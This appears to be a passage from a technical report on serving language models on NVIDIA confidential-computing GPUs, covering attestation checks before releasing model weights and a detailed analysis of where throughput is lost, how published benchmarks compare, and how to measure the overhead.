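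Customers can also run containers, which package a program with the software it needs, inside confidential virtual machines. The first general release of NVIDIA's design for this supported the H100 and H200, and version 1.1.0 added the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version for AI companies that want to run their models on dedicated machines in somebody else's data centre.

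Many programs run in confidential mode without changes. NVIDIA advertises this for programs in general, but its 2025 release notes list functions that fail in that mode. For example, a program cannot register its own memory for direct access by the GPU, and several programs cannot share the GPU through NVIDIA's usual sharing service. The release also lacked support for some mismatched driver and CUDA versions that normally work together. It is worth testing the exact serving software before signing a long contract.

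### What to check before sending the weights

Once the owner has released the decryption key, a failed check comes too late. The owner's key server should therefore enforce these conditions automatically:

- **The processor's report is valid and recent.** It must come from up-to-date hardware and match the expected virtual machine, including the software that checks the GPU. Since interposers can be used to forge such reports, the owner also needs some assurance about who can physically reach the server.
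- **The GPU's report is valid and contains the verifier's random number.** The certificates must be unrevoked, and every measurement must match NVIDIA's expected value.
- **The GPU is in full confidential mode.** NVIDIA also provides a developer mode, which encrypts traffic in the same way but leaves the performance counters readable. The GPU then accepts work without waiting for attestation, so a running model proves nothing. The attestation check does fail in this mode.
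- **The firmware, driver and mode form a supported combination.** NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists these. Updates need planning, because NVIDIA does not support going back from version 1.8.0 of its Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier.

The owner must also know who can log in to the virtual machine. Many companies manage their cloud programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware does not prevent this because software inside the virtual machine accepts the request. The administrator could then read the model's key or the users' prompts.

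EnclaveX releases secrets to a particular program instead of to the whole machine. An extra component in the operating system hashes the running program and sends the signed hash to a key server that has already checked the virtual machine and the GPU. The server releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the owner's policy. EnclaveX also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. In tests with an 8-billion-weight model on an H200, it caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine and GPU.

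An owner who does not want to add such a system can remove remote login from the virtual machine's software before the machine starts. The processor's report then covers that change too, so the key server can reject any machine that still allows logins.

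## Where time is lost when serving from one confidential GPU

Once a model's weights are in HBM, a confidential GPU reads them about as fast as an ordinary one. Serving can still be slower because the CPU directs the GPU at every step of generating an answer, and everything they exchange has to cross an encrypted boundary. The loss depends mostly on the serving software. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses from under 1% to 48%.

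Their study dates from June 2026. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential AI market, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the overhead can be low. But they ran each model with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks, and they published the unfavorable results along with the favorable ones.

### One decode step

A decode step adds one token to every conversation in the batch. It involves the processor and the GPU in turn:

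1. The scheduler, a part of the serving program that runs on the processor, decides which conversations take part. It copies a few short lists to the GPU, such as where to find each conversation's cache. These copies cross the boundary.
2. The processor tells the GPU which kernels to run. A kernel is a small GPU program that does one piece of work, such as a matrix multiplication. Each kernel submission crosses the boundary, and a step can need hundreds of them.
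3. The GPU runs the kernels, reading the weights and the KV cache from HBM. Nothing crosses the boundary.
4. The GPU chooses the next token for each conversation and copies the results back to the virtual machine. This is another crossing.
5. The serving program turns the tokens into text, sends it to the users and checks which answers are complete.

An ordinary GPU fetches commands and data directly from the processor's memory. In confidential mode, both have to go through encrypted bounce buffers.

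Time is lost to the number of crossings and the waiting they cause, rather than to the amount of data or the work of encrypting it. The new tokens for 128 conversations take up only about 512 bytes. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting a small copy takes 3 to 6 microseconds (µs) regardless of its size, and that encryption used only 0.5% of processor time while vLLM was decoding.

### Why the arithmetic is almost unaffected

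The data a kernel needs is already in HBM, so it doesn't have to cross the encrypted link, and the same cores do the arithmetic in both modes.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a B300. They work for Phala, another company in this market. A large matrix multiplication ran at 1,574 trillion operations per second with protection off and 1,570 trillion with it on. They then recorded 96,000 multiplications so that the GPU could run them all without further instructions. The sequence took 7.03 seconds without protection and 7.04 with it.

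Those tests depend on computing speed, but decoding depends more on memory bandwidth. In a separate test that read and wrote HBM, Yin and Wang measured 9% less bandwidth in confidential mode, and they do not explain why. If the memory were that much slower, decoding a large model would slow down by nearly a tenth. Asad and Grunseid saw differences of less than 1% when they served a 72-billion-parameter model to between one and 32 users, so the memory itself is probably not the cause of the lower measurement.

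The older H100 behaves the same way. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, ran standard GPU programs on one. Kernels whose data was already on the GPU took 0.48% longer on average in confidential mode. Starting a kernel took 42% longer.

### The cost of submitting a kernel

To measure a submission by itself, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program without any serving software. Submitting one kernel took 3.45 µs with protection off and 15.7 µs with it on:

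15.7 − 3.45 = 12.25 µs

Waiting for the GPU without giving it any work took 1.62 µs with protection off and 1.67 µs with it on, so the extra time comes from the submission. The paper's overhead figure of 3.5 times is the extra time divided by the original time, so a submission takes about 4.6 times as long with protection on.

The 12 µs submission time is for a GPU used alone. It rose to about 31 µs when the same machine ran as a confidential group of eight GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) report a similar increase on the B300, from 7.4 to 26 µs, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Their company, Tinfoil, also sells confidential inference.

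Researchers disagree about where the extra time goes. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU's control processor, and cite Gu and colleagues in support. But Gu and colleagues traced only the driver's management commands on that channel, not the closed route that ordinary programs use to submit kernels.

Yang and colleagues recorded the function calls behind a submission on an H100. Confidential mode added requests from the virtual machine to the hypervisor and work to set up shared memory, and they attribute most of the delay to the hypervisor requests. Verma and Drean likewise found that most of the time was spent on preparation before encryption started, and they expect that this can be fixed.

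For planning purposes, the cause matters less than the count. Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula:

extra time per step ≈ submissions per step × 12 µs

### Does the formula explain vLLM's slowdown?

Asad and Grunseid applied the formula to vLLM serving Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to eight conversations at once. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of one third. Since each step produces eight tokens, the time per step follows from the throughput:

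- protection off: 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms
- protection on: 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms
- difference: 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 ms
- submissions needed to explain it: 2.28 ms / 12.25 µs ≈ 185

The paper gets 185 by "working backward from the measured numbers", so multiplying it by 12 µs is bound to give 2.28 ms again. The paper presents this match as confirmation, saying that 185 is exactly the number of submissions vLLM makes, but it reports no separate count.

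The number is plausible because, according to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM records each step in pieces, breaking the recording at every attention layer. A model with several dozen layers would then need one submission for each piece and at least one more for each attention layer between pieces.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. Later in the paper, Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the same vLLM slowdown to the scheduler having to wait for each token to be copied back. The two explanations cannot each account for the whole 2.28 ms. In Yin and Wang's tests of vLLM with a 27-billion-parameter model, recording the whole step in one piece should have removed most of the submissions, but it made the step slightly slower.

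The difference in workload may explain that result. A processor can submit kernels while the GPU is still running earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found that slow submissions did little harm to programs with long-running kernels, because the GPU always had work waiting. Yin and Wang served 128 conversations at once, and their steps took more than 20 ms, compared with 4.51 ms in the other test. This gave the processor far more time to submit kernels while the GPU was busy.

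### A test with a known number of submissions

Asad and Grunseid also built a synthetic probe that imitates a decode step for eight conversations in a model with 36 layers. It runs five matrix multiplications per layer and one for the output, then copies a token back. The number of submissions, 181, is known in advance.

They ran the probe both in eager mode, where the processor submits each kernel separately, and with a CUDA graph. To create the graph, the processor runs the step once while NVIDIA's software records the kernels and their order. The processor then replays the whole recording with one submission.

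| Mode | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eager | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 3.71 ms | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 0.09 ms | 1.04 times |

The formula predicts a loss of 181 × 12.25 µs, or about 2.2 ms, for the eager run. The measured loss was 3.7 ms, so the formula underestimates it by 40%. Each submission would have to add about 20 µs to account for the full loss. Asad and Grunseid do not discuss the gap. Submitting a real matrix multiplication may take longer than submitting the kernel in their first test.

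The formula fits a shorter loop of nine kernels much better. Recording the loop as a graph avoids eight submissions, which at 15.7 µs each should save about 126 µs. The measured time fell by 127 µs, from 172.6 µs to 45.2 µs. The formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, but it is not reliable to the nearest submission.

The evidence that CUDA graphs reduce the loss is stronger than the evidence for the formula. In the probe, a CUDA graph removed nearly all of the loss. Graphs also help without protection, as Chen's H100 test showed. With graphs turned off, vLLM produced 246 tokens per second on the unprotected B200, about a seventh of its normal speed. Confidential mode cut that to 127, a loss of 48%.

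The next table applies the formula to the 70 GB model, using the minimum step times calculated earlier for Blackwell Ultra, which are 9.1 ms for one conversation of 8,192 tokens and 14.1 ms for sixteen. It assumes ten kernels in each of the 80 layers. For the graph in pieces, it assumes 81 pieces with one attention kernel between consecutive pieces.

| How the processor submits a step | Submissions | Extra time | Increase, 1 conversation | Increase, 16 conversations |
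| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eager | 800 | 9.8 ms | 108% | 70% |
| Graph in pieces | 161 | 2.0 ms | 22% | 14% |
| One graph | 1 | 0.01 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The table also assumes that the GPU is idle during the extra time. With a graph in pieces, the 161 submissions take about 2.5 ms in total, and much of that could overlap with more than 9 ms of GPU work. In eager mode, the submissions take 12.6 ms, longer than the GPU's work for a single conversation, so even perfect overlap would leave the GPU idle some of the time.

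### Waiting for each token

CUDA graphs do not fix the delay at the end of a step, when the program copies the new tokens back to the CPU. Without protection, this copy is asynchronous, and the scheduler prepares the next step while the copy runs. The GPU already has the new tokens in its memory, so it can start the next step before the CPU has seen them. In serving programs, this is called overlap scheduling.

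In confidential mode, the request for the copy can block the scheduler until the copy is complete:

1. The scheduler submits a step and asks for a copy of its tokens.
2. The copy cannot begin until the GPU has finished the step, so the scheduler waits.
3. The GPU finishes, and the encrypted tokens pass through the bounce buffer. The processor decrypts them.
4. Only now can the scheduler prepare and submit the next step. The GPU has nothing to do in the meantime.

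Programmers can easily miss this, because the software still accepts the instruction to copy in the background. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the call held up the program anyway. Spreading small copies over sixteen queues did not help either, because the copies still went through one at a time, at about 40 µs each.

Asad and Grunseid measured the consequences using Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion 16-bit weights. They served it with unmodified SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM, with overlap scheduling turned on.

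| Conversations | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Throughput lost | GPU utilisation, off | GPU utilisation, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% | 67% | 52% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% | 69% | 57% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | 74% | 57% |

With 64 conversations, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and the time to first token from 259 to 409 ms. The GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was idle more often.

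A larger batch did not reduce the loss. The throughput figures imply that confidential mode added about 2.2 ms to each step with 16 conversations and 3.7 ms with 64, whereas a fixed delay would have become a smaller share of each step as the steps grew longer. The increase makes sense if the GPU is waiting for the scheduler, which has more work to do when there are more conversations.

Slow submissions may also have contributed. The paper's summary describes this set-up as eager, but the paper says elsewhere that its single-GPU decode runs used graphs.

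Yin and Wang found a related problem at the start of the step. Their vLLM server lost 26% of its throughput on a B300 with 128 conversations, and they profiled it to find which operations had slowed down. At each step, vLLM made six small copies to the GPU from newly allocated memory. The average time per copy rose from 32 to 1,389 µs. Together, these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds the server lost during the profile.

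Combining some of the copies saved only about 1 ms per step, and reusing the memory saved nothing. Turning off overlap scheduling cut the time per output token from 31.1 to 26.9 ms, compared with 26.6 ms on an unprotected server with overlap also off. This suggests that the copies had spent most of their time waiting for one another. The evidence comes from single runs and timings inside the virtual machine, so it cannot show exactly what the driver was doing.

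### Moving the wait to another thread

Turning off overlap is a quick but partial fix, because the GPU then always has to wait for the scheduler. This wait made Yin and Wang's unprotected server 8% slower. In confidential mode, turning off overlap still raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which closed 57% of the gap to the fastest unprotected setting (4,522 tokens per second).

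A better fix keeps the overlap and moves the blocked copy to a separate worker thread, which waits for the tokens while the scheduler prepares and submits the next step. The copy is no faster, but it no longer delays the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid report that this change cut the time per output token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. They also stopped the serving software from requesting pinned memory, which normally speeds up transfers by fixing data in place but brought no benefit in their confidential virtual machine. Finally, they corrected the timer that the software uses to choose its kernels.

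They then tested the modified software on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256, the difference between confidential and ordinary mode ranged from −0.2% to 0.6% for one to 32 conversations, which is within measurement error. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

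This is the closest of their single-GPU tests to the 70 GB example, and the result is encouraging. But the repair accounts for only part of the fall from 39% to about 1%, because the two figures come from different models. A larger model takes longer over each step, so a delay of 2 or 3 ms would have reduced its throughput by a smaller percentage even without the repair. Asad and Grunseid give no result for the 72-billion-parameter model on unmodified software.

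In June 2026, they wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving programs. NVIDIA lists it among its improvements to SGLang, and Verma and Drean also found it in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program. Yin and Wang wrote a version for vLLM in about 30 lines of code, which raised confidential throughput on an H200 by 6 to 7%. Deployers should check whether the exact version they plan to run includes the change.

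### A model that never used overlap

Some models cannot use overlap scheduling in SGLang. Nemotron-3-Super-120B, for example, combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next. Because each update depends on the previous step, SGLang turns overlap off with confidential mode on or off, so the model loses no overlap when it runs in confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid served this model with CUDA graphs on one B200.

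| Conversations | Throughput lost | Time per output token, off | Time per output token, on | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2.8% | 12.36 ms | 12.69 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 32 | 2.4% | 15.88 ms | 16.23 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 64 | 1.7% | 21.81 ms | 22.17 ms | 0.36 ms |

The extra time hardly changes with the number of conversations, so its share falls as the steps get longer. Asad and Grunseid estimate the remaining overhead at about 11 µs of encryption set-up per step, but the differences they measured are about thirty times as large. Yin and Wang's vLLM server also took 0.36 ms longer per token in confidential mode after they turned overlap off. The two groups used different models, GPUs and serving programs, so the close match may be a coincidence.

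Still, a third of a millisecond per step is a sensible allowance for a server that uses graphs with overlap turned off. For the 70 GB model on Blackwell Ultra, it would add about 4% to the minimum step time with one conversation and 2.5% with sixteen.

With 16 conversations on Nemotron, recording prefill in graphs as well cut the time to first token from 1,114 to 380 ms in confidential mode and from 1,058 to 355 ms without protection. The saving was nearly the same in both modes, so a deployer who turns on prefill graphs only in confidential mode would underestimate how much protection slows serving.

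### Finding the fault on a real server

A slow confidential server may have several of these faults at once. The steps below first check for measurement errors and then separate the causes.

1. **Restart the machine before each comparison.** Programs that shared the GPU earlier can leave it in a bad state. It then shows 100% utilisation and a higher power draw, although throughput is lower. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss for a workload whose real loss was 2%. After the restart, run the same model, software and load with protection on and off.

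2. **Compare GPU utilisation and power draw.** If both are much lower in confidential mode, the GPU is waiting for the processor. With Qwen3-8B and 64 conversations, utilisation fell by 17 percentage points and power by 144 watts. With Nemotron and the same number of conversations, utilisation stayed at 83% and power fell by only 16 watts.

3. **Make sure that CUDA graphs are on.** Some debugging and research tools force the server into eager mode. A loss that shrinks quickly as the batch grows also points to the cost of submissions. The remedy is to record as much of the step as the software allows, then measure again, since a full recording is not always faster than one in pieces.

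4. **Turn off overlap scheduling in both modes.** If the gap between the modes nearly disappears, blocked copies were holding up the scheduler. The lasting remedy is a version of the serving program with the worker thread. Until one is available, keep whichever setting gives the higher throughput in confidential mode.

5. **Check how the software chooses its kernels.** Many programs time several versions of a kernel at start-up and keep the fastest. They usually rely on CUDA event timers, which NVIDIA restricts in confidential mode because precise timings could reveal what a program is doing. The timers can even return negative values, so the software may settle on a slow kernel. The remedy is a version that reads the GPU's global timer instead. NVIDIA says that FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, now does this in confidential mode.

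6. **Look at the processor time spent on encryption.** It should be close to zero during decoding. Large transfers can keep most of a processor core busy with encryption, so a high figure suggests that weights or cached data are crossing the link when they should be in HBM.

7. **Trace the remaining delay from the processor's side.** NVIDIA's profiler cannot record individual kernels in full confidential mode, but it can still record the virtual machine's system calls. Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU to a debug mode to time single submissions. That mode adds delays of its own and weakens the protection, so it is suitable only for finding out where time goes, with test data. Throughput figures should come from a separate run in full confidential mode, timed with an ordinary clock.

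## Measured throughput and latency, and how to compare the figures

Published estimates of how much throughput a server loses in confidential mode range from almost none to more than a third. Part of that range reflects real differences in models, software and load. The rest arises because researchers used different denominators to calculate the loss, and some tested servers that were overloaded or partly idle.

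### Putting every figure on one scale

Suppose a server produces 100 tokens per second with protection off and 80 with it on. It has lost 20% of its throughput. One could also write that the unprotected server is 25% faster, since 20 is a quarter of 80. A gap g calculated in this second way converts to a loss as follows:

loss = g / (1 + g)

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith, reports throughput gaps as a percentage of the protected throughput. The gaps were 17.7% and 21.1% for two models served from one H100, which means protection reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The two measures differ more when the gap is larger. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, by Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), found 45 to 70% more throughput without protection on a server that kept swapping models, which is a loss of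 31 to 41%.

The gap equals the extra capacity a deployer needs. At a 20% throughput loss, it takes five protected servers to do the work of four unprotected ones, which is 25% more. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, a range deployers can use to buy hardware without converting it.

The formula also converts an increase in time per token into a loss of throughput, as long as the number of conversations stays the same. If each token takes twice as long, throughput halves, so a 100% latency overhead is a 50% throughput loss.

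For EnclaveX, Schambach and colleagues report that confidential mode on an H200 reduced throughput by 35.0 to 62.8% and lengthened the time between tokens by 35.2 to 73.9%. The throughput losses were probably 26 to 39%, because the two reported ranges fit together if the drop in throughput was divided by the confidential figure. Their chart's caption suggests that they divided by the unprotected figure, but a server that lost 62.8% of its unprotected throughput would take 169% longer per token, more than twice the largest increase they measured.

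### The studies side by side

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the researchers worked for Phala, the company behind Yin and Wang's later study. io.net, which rents out GPUs, helped to pay for the 2024 work. Some of the EnclaveX researchers work for Scontain, whose SCONE software EnclaveX uses, or for the cloud provider STACKIT. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, published its own benchmark in 2026.

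| Study | GPU | Model | Serving software | Load | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 request at a time | 6.8% |
| | | Phi-3 14B | | | 4.6% |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | | | −0.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 request at a time | 8.8% |
| | | Phi-3 14B | | | 6.2% |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | | | 2.3% |
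| Wang and colleagues | H100, 80 GB | Mistral 7B | Not named | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Batches of 1 to 64 | 26 to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 8-bit | SGLang 0.5.12, patched | 4 to 256 conversations | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4.4 to 7.5% on the H100, in the same range as the first rows. Llama 3.1 8B appears twice on the same type of GPU, once with a loss of 9% and once with 26 to 39%, so neither the hardware nor the model's size can explain the difference.

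### How a small delay becomes a large percentage

With one request at a time, the time per token is the inverse of the throughput. On the H100, Llama 3.1 8B took 7.56 ms per token with confidential mode off and 8.11 ms with it on, a difference of about 0.56 ms. For Phi-3 14B, the difference was 0.69 ms. The larger model had the longer delay, but each of its tokens took nearly twice as long to generate, so its percentage slowdown was smaller.

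The delay seems to grow with the number of layers, though two models are too few to be sure. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Phi-3 14B has 40, and the delay per layer is about 17 µs for both models on the H100 and 23 µs for both on the H200. That would make sense if most of the delay comes from submitting kernels, since each layer needs its own kernels.

The near-zero result for the 70-billion-weight model should be treated with more caution. The model ran at only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 400 ms, although the GPU could read all the weights in about 9 ms at 4 bits per weight. The software was so slow that a delay of one or two milliseconds would be indistinguishable from measurement noise.

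That delay would be noticeable on a faster server. For the 70 GB model, 80 layers at 23 µs each add about 1.8 ms per token. Adding this to the minimum step time on an H200 gives a loss of up to 11% for one user and up to 7% for sixteen. Verma and Drean report a loss of only 1% for Llama 3.3 70B on one H200, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but they give no speeds or load for either model.

The same arithmetic shows that a faster baseline explains only part of EnclaveX's losses. Its 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B has about half as many bytes to read as a 16-bit one, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time per token. But the H200 needs at least 1.6 ms to read those weights, so an increase of 73.9% means that confidential mode added at least 1.2 ms per token, compared with 0.7 ms in the earlier test on the same type of GPU. Something else in the set-up made the delay longer, and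 the serving software is the most obvious candidate. The machine was also a pre-production system, which may have behaved differently from one on sale.

### Time to first token on an overloaded server

Zhu and colleagues found that the time to first token for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 rose by 19%, from 24 to 29 milliseconds, which no user would notice. Wang and colleagues found a similar percentage increase for Mistral 7B, also on an H100, but that 21.8% was a rise from 280 to 341 seconds.

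The five-minute wait with the 7-billion-weight model was due to requests queueing rather than the time needed to read a prompt. Wang and colleagues sent the server 10 requests per second, but in their other experiment it never completed more than 1.54 per second. For Qwen3-30B-A3B they sent 5 per second, and the server completed at most 1.01.

A short calculation shows how much of the wait this explains. If requests arrive at a rate r and the server completes them at a rate C, the nth request arrives after n/r seconds and the server reaches it after about n/C seconds. For a test of N requests, the average wait is therefore about

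(N / 2) × (1/C − 1/r)

The paper does not give N, but 1,000 requests would fit all four results.

| Model | Mode | Requests completed per second | Predicted wait | Reported time to first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Off | 1.54 | 275 s | 280 s |
| Mistral 7B | On | 1.32 | 329 s | 341 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Off | 1.01 | 395 s | 395 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | On | 0.84 | 495 s | 504 s |

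The increases of 21.8% and 27.8% in time to first token mostly reflect the loss of throughput. A longer test would have produced longer waits. These increases don't measure how quickly an answer starts on a server that keeps up with its users.

The time spent generating the answer is the total request time minus the time to first token. In confidential mode it rose from 35.2 to 40.4 seconds for Mistral and from 19.9 to 22.8 seconds for Qwen, about 15% in both cases. This part of the data therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be more sensitive to confidential mode. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also effectively the smaller model for speed, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, fewer than Mistral does.

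### Close to saturation

Wang and colleagues' second experiment is more useful for planning. They kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever another finished, and averaged three trials at each concurrency level. The losses were 10 to 17% when converted to the common scale.

With protection on, Qwen reached its maximum of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. With protection off, it reached 0.97 at the same load and 1.01 at 40. Because the confidential server saturated sooner, a latency overhead measured at one load may not hold at others. At 32 requests in progress, its median time to first token was 20.8 seconds, against 2.9 seconds without protection. At 40 and 50, when both servers were saturated, the difference was under 10%. For Mistral at 48 requests, the confidential server was 23% quicker to start its answers.

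The simplest textbook queue shows why. Requests arrive at random, the server handles one at a time, and the average time from arrival to completion is

1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

A server might handle 1 request per second without protection and 0.85 with it, a 15% loss of capacity. At 0.4 requests per second, that loss would raise the average time per request from 1.7 to 2.2 seconds. At 0.8 requests per second, the same loss would raise it from 5 to 20 seconds. Real servers batch their requests, so these exact times do not apply to them, but their queues also lengthen sharply near capacity.

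In an academic paper, *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park and Thans (2026) found that when requests arrived over time, the overhead in total latency was often twice the throughput loss in offline tests. They attribute the difference to queueing.

Testing a lightly loaded server understates the throughput loss. Yin and Wang limited one test on a B300 to 1.19 requests per second and measured a loss of 1.1%. The server could keep up with that rate with confidential computing on or off, so it produced nearly all the tokens requested in both cases. Without that limit, other models on the same type of GPU lost up to 27.6%.

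### NVIDIA's figure of 98%

NVIDIA states in its post that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance. The underlying results, for answers of 1,024 tokens, are more varied.

| Conversations | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
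| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen settings kept 98% or more. The average loss was 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. These are good results for a model of this size, but a deployer with short prompts and a busy server should plan for a loss of 5 to 8% rather than 2%.

According to the post, NVIDIA measured time to first token and the table includes it, but the table has no such column. The table does show changes in time per output token, each with a minus sign. The signs must mean worse performance, rather than faster tokens in confidential mode, because throughput fell by nearly the same percentages.

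Two other details make the result hard to apply to other setups. NVIDIA does not state how many of the eight GPUs it used or how it divided the model among them, though the weights take up about 397 GB and so need at least two B300s. NVIDIA also ran the baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs. If that option would have helped the unprotected server, the loss compared with a fully tuned unprotected server is larger than the table shows.

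### Which explanations the data support

Larger batches are expected to reduce the loss, but they did so in only some tests. In the EnclaveX tests, the overhead tended to fall as the batch size grew from 1 to 64. On Yin and Wang's B300, the loss fell from 22% with 128 conversations to 17% with 512. On the H100, Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.2% for Llama 3.1 8B at full load, half the figure for a single request. But on their H200, the loss for Phi-3 14B rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. NVIDIA's losses with short prompts also grew up to 128 conversations, as did losses on unmodified SGLang. A deployer can therefore expect larger batches to help only if the delay per step stays constant.

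The evidence that overhead falls with longer texts is thinner than the usual advice suggests. Zhu and colleagues reported such a fall, but for Llama 3.1 8B on the H100 the overhead only dropped from 7.2% for the shortest texts to 6.7% for the longest, and no text exceeded 1,500 tokens. Verma and Drean saw a bigger change on a B300 with eight conversations. The loss was 22% with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, and 11% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512. They changed both lengths at once, so the test cannot separate the effect of prompt length from that of answer length.

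The benefit of long prompts is clearer for time to first token. In the EnclaveX tests, with one request at a time, the increase fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as prompts grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens. But Park and Thans note that many servers split long prompts into chunks so that other users don't have to wait for the whole prompt to be processed. Each chunk needs its own encrypted exchanges, which increases the overhead.

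Differences in software are the best-supported explanation for the differences between the figures. Park and Thans measured losses of 1 to 13% with vLLM and 3 to 66% with SGLang, across several models. They also found that some of SGLang's compilation settings, which speed up an ordinary server, slowed the confidential one. Yet NVIDIA's patched SGLang lost at most 7.5%, so a deployer needs to know the version and patches behind a figure as well as the program. Results for TensorRT-LLM show a similar contrast. EnclaveX used version 0.17, while Verma and Drean used a much later one and measured an increase of about 1% in the time between tokens. The worker thread that they found in the later version may explain the difference, but the two tests also used different GPUs and models, and nobody has published a comparison of the two versions on one machine.

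Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, also raises the overhead. It usually saves time but adds exchanges between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean saw the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU rise from 21–26% to about 70%. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for keeping users' data apart, reports a much smaller increase, with the largest loss rising from 7% to 10.7%. Its figures include the overhead of both the system and confidential mode.

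### A measurement protocol

None of these studies can replace a test of the deployer's own model and traffic. The following procedure avoids the errors described above.

1. **Use one machine and change only the mode.** Keep the same GPU, disk, model files, software version and prompts. The change covers both the GPU's setting and the confidential virtual machine, so the baseline should be an ordinary virtual machine if that is what the deployer would otherwise rent.

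2. **Tune each mode separately, then compare the best results.** Yin and Wang's H200 lost 11.2% with overlap scheduling on in both modes and 1.3% with it off in both. But the fastest unprotected setting produced 3,497 tokens per second and the fastest confidential one 3,133, a loss of 10.4%. That last figure is what a customer gives up. A comparison with a deliberately slower baseline hides it.

3. **Restart, warm up and fix the measurement window.** After the restart, the server should run until its speed settles, because start-up time dilutes the overhead. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 13% for one model over a whole benchmark and 26% in a warmed-up window, although the two configurations also differed in other ways.

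4. **Repeat each important test at least five times.** Asad and Grunseid ran the same model, load and text lengths several times on eight GPUs. Two single comparisons gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. Two sessions with five runs per mode gave 3.6% and 2.8%. Asad and Grunseid put the noise of a single run at about 2 percentage points, so one pair of runs cannot distinguish a loss of 1% from one of 3%.

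5. **Increase the load until throughput stops rising, and then go further.** Start with one request in progress and double the number each time, with smaller steps near the ceiling. Do this in both modes, since they may saturate at different points. Then send requests at fixed rates below the confidential server's ceiling, for example at 50, 70 and 90% of it, and use the same rates for the unprotected server. These runs show what users would experience. If the queue keeps growing during a run, discard its latency figures.

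6. **Record the slowest requests as well as the median.** The 95th and 99th percentiles of both time to first token and time per output token show what the least fortunate users get. Wang and colleagues published no such figures, but their data hint at why they matter. With 50 requests always in progress, the mean time per request is 50 divided by the throughput, which gives 49.5 seconds without protection and 59.5 with it, an increase of 20%. The median rose by only about 9%. Either the slow requests suffered more than the typical ones, or the start and end of each trial distorted the averages. A run of 1,000 requests has only ten above the 99th percentile, so this step needs long runs.

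7. **Keep the raw numbers and compare usable capacity.** First set a latency target, such as a first token within two seconds for 99% of requests. Then find the highest request rate at which each mode meets it. If the unprotected server manages 8 requests per second and the confidential one 7, the loss is 12.5%, and the deployer needs eight confidential servers for every seven ordinary ones.

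## Splitting a model across several confidential GPUs

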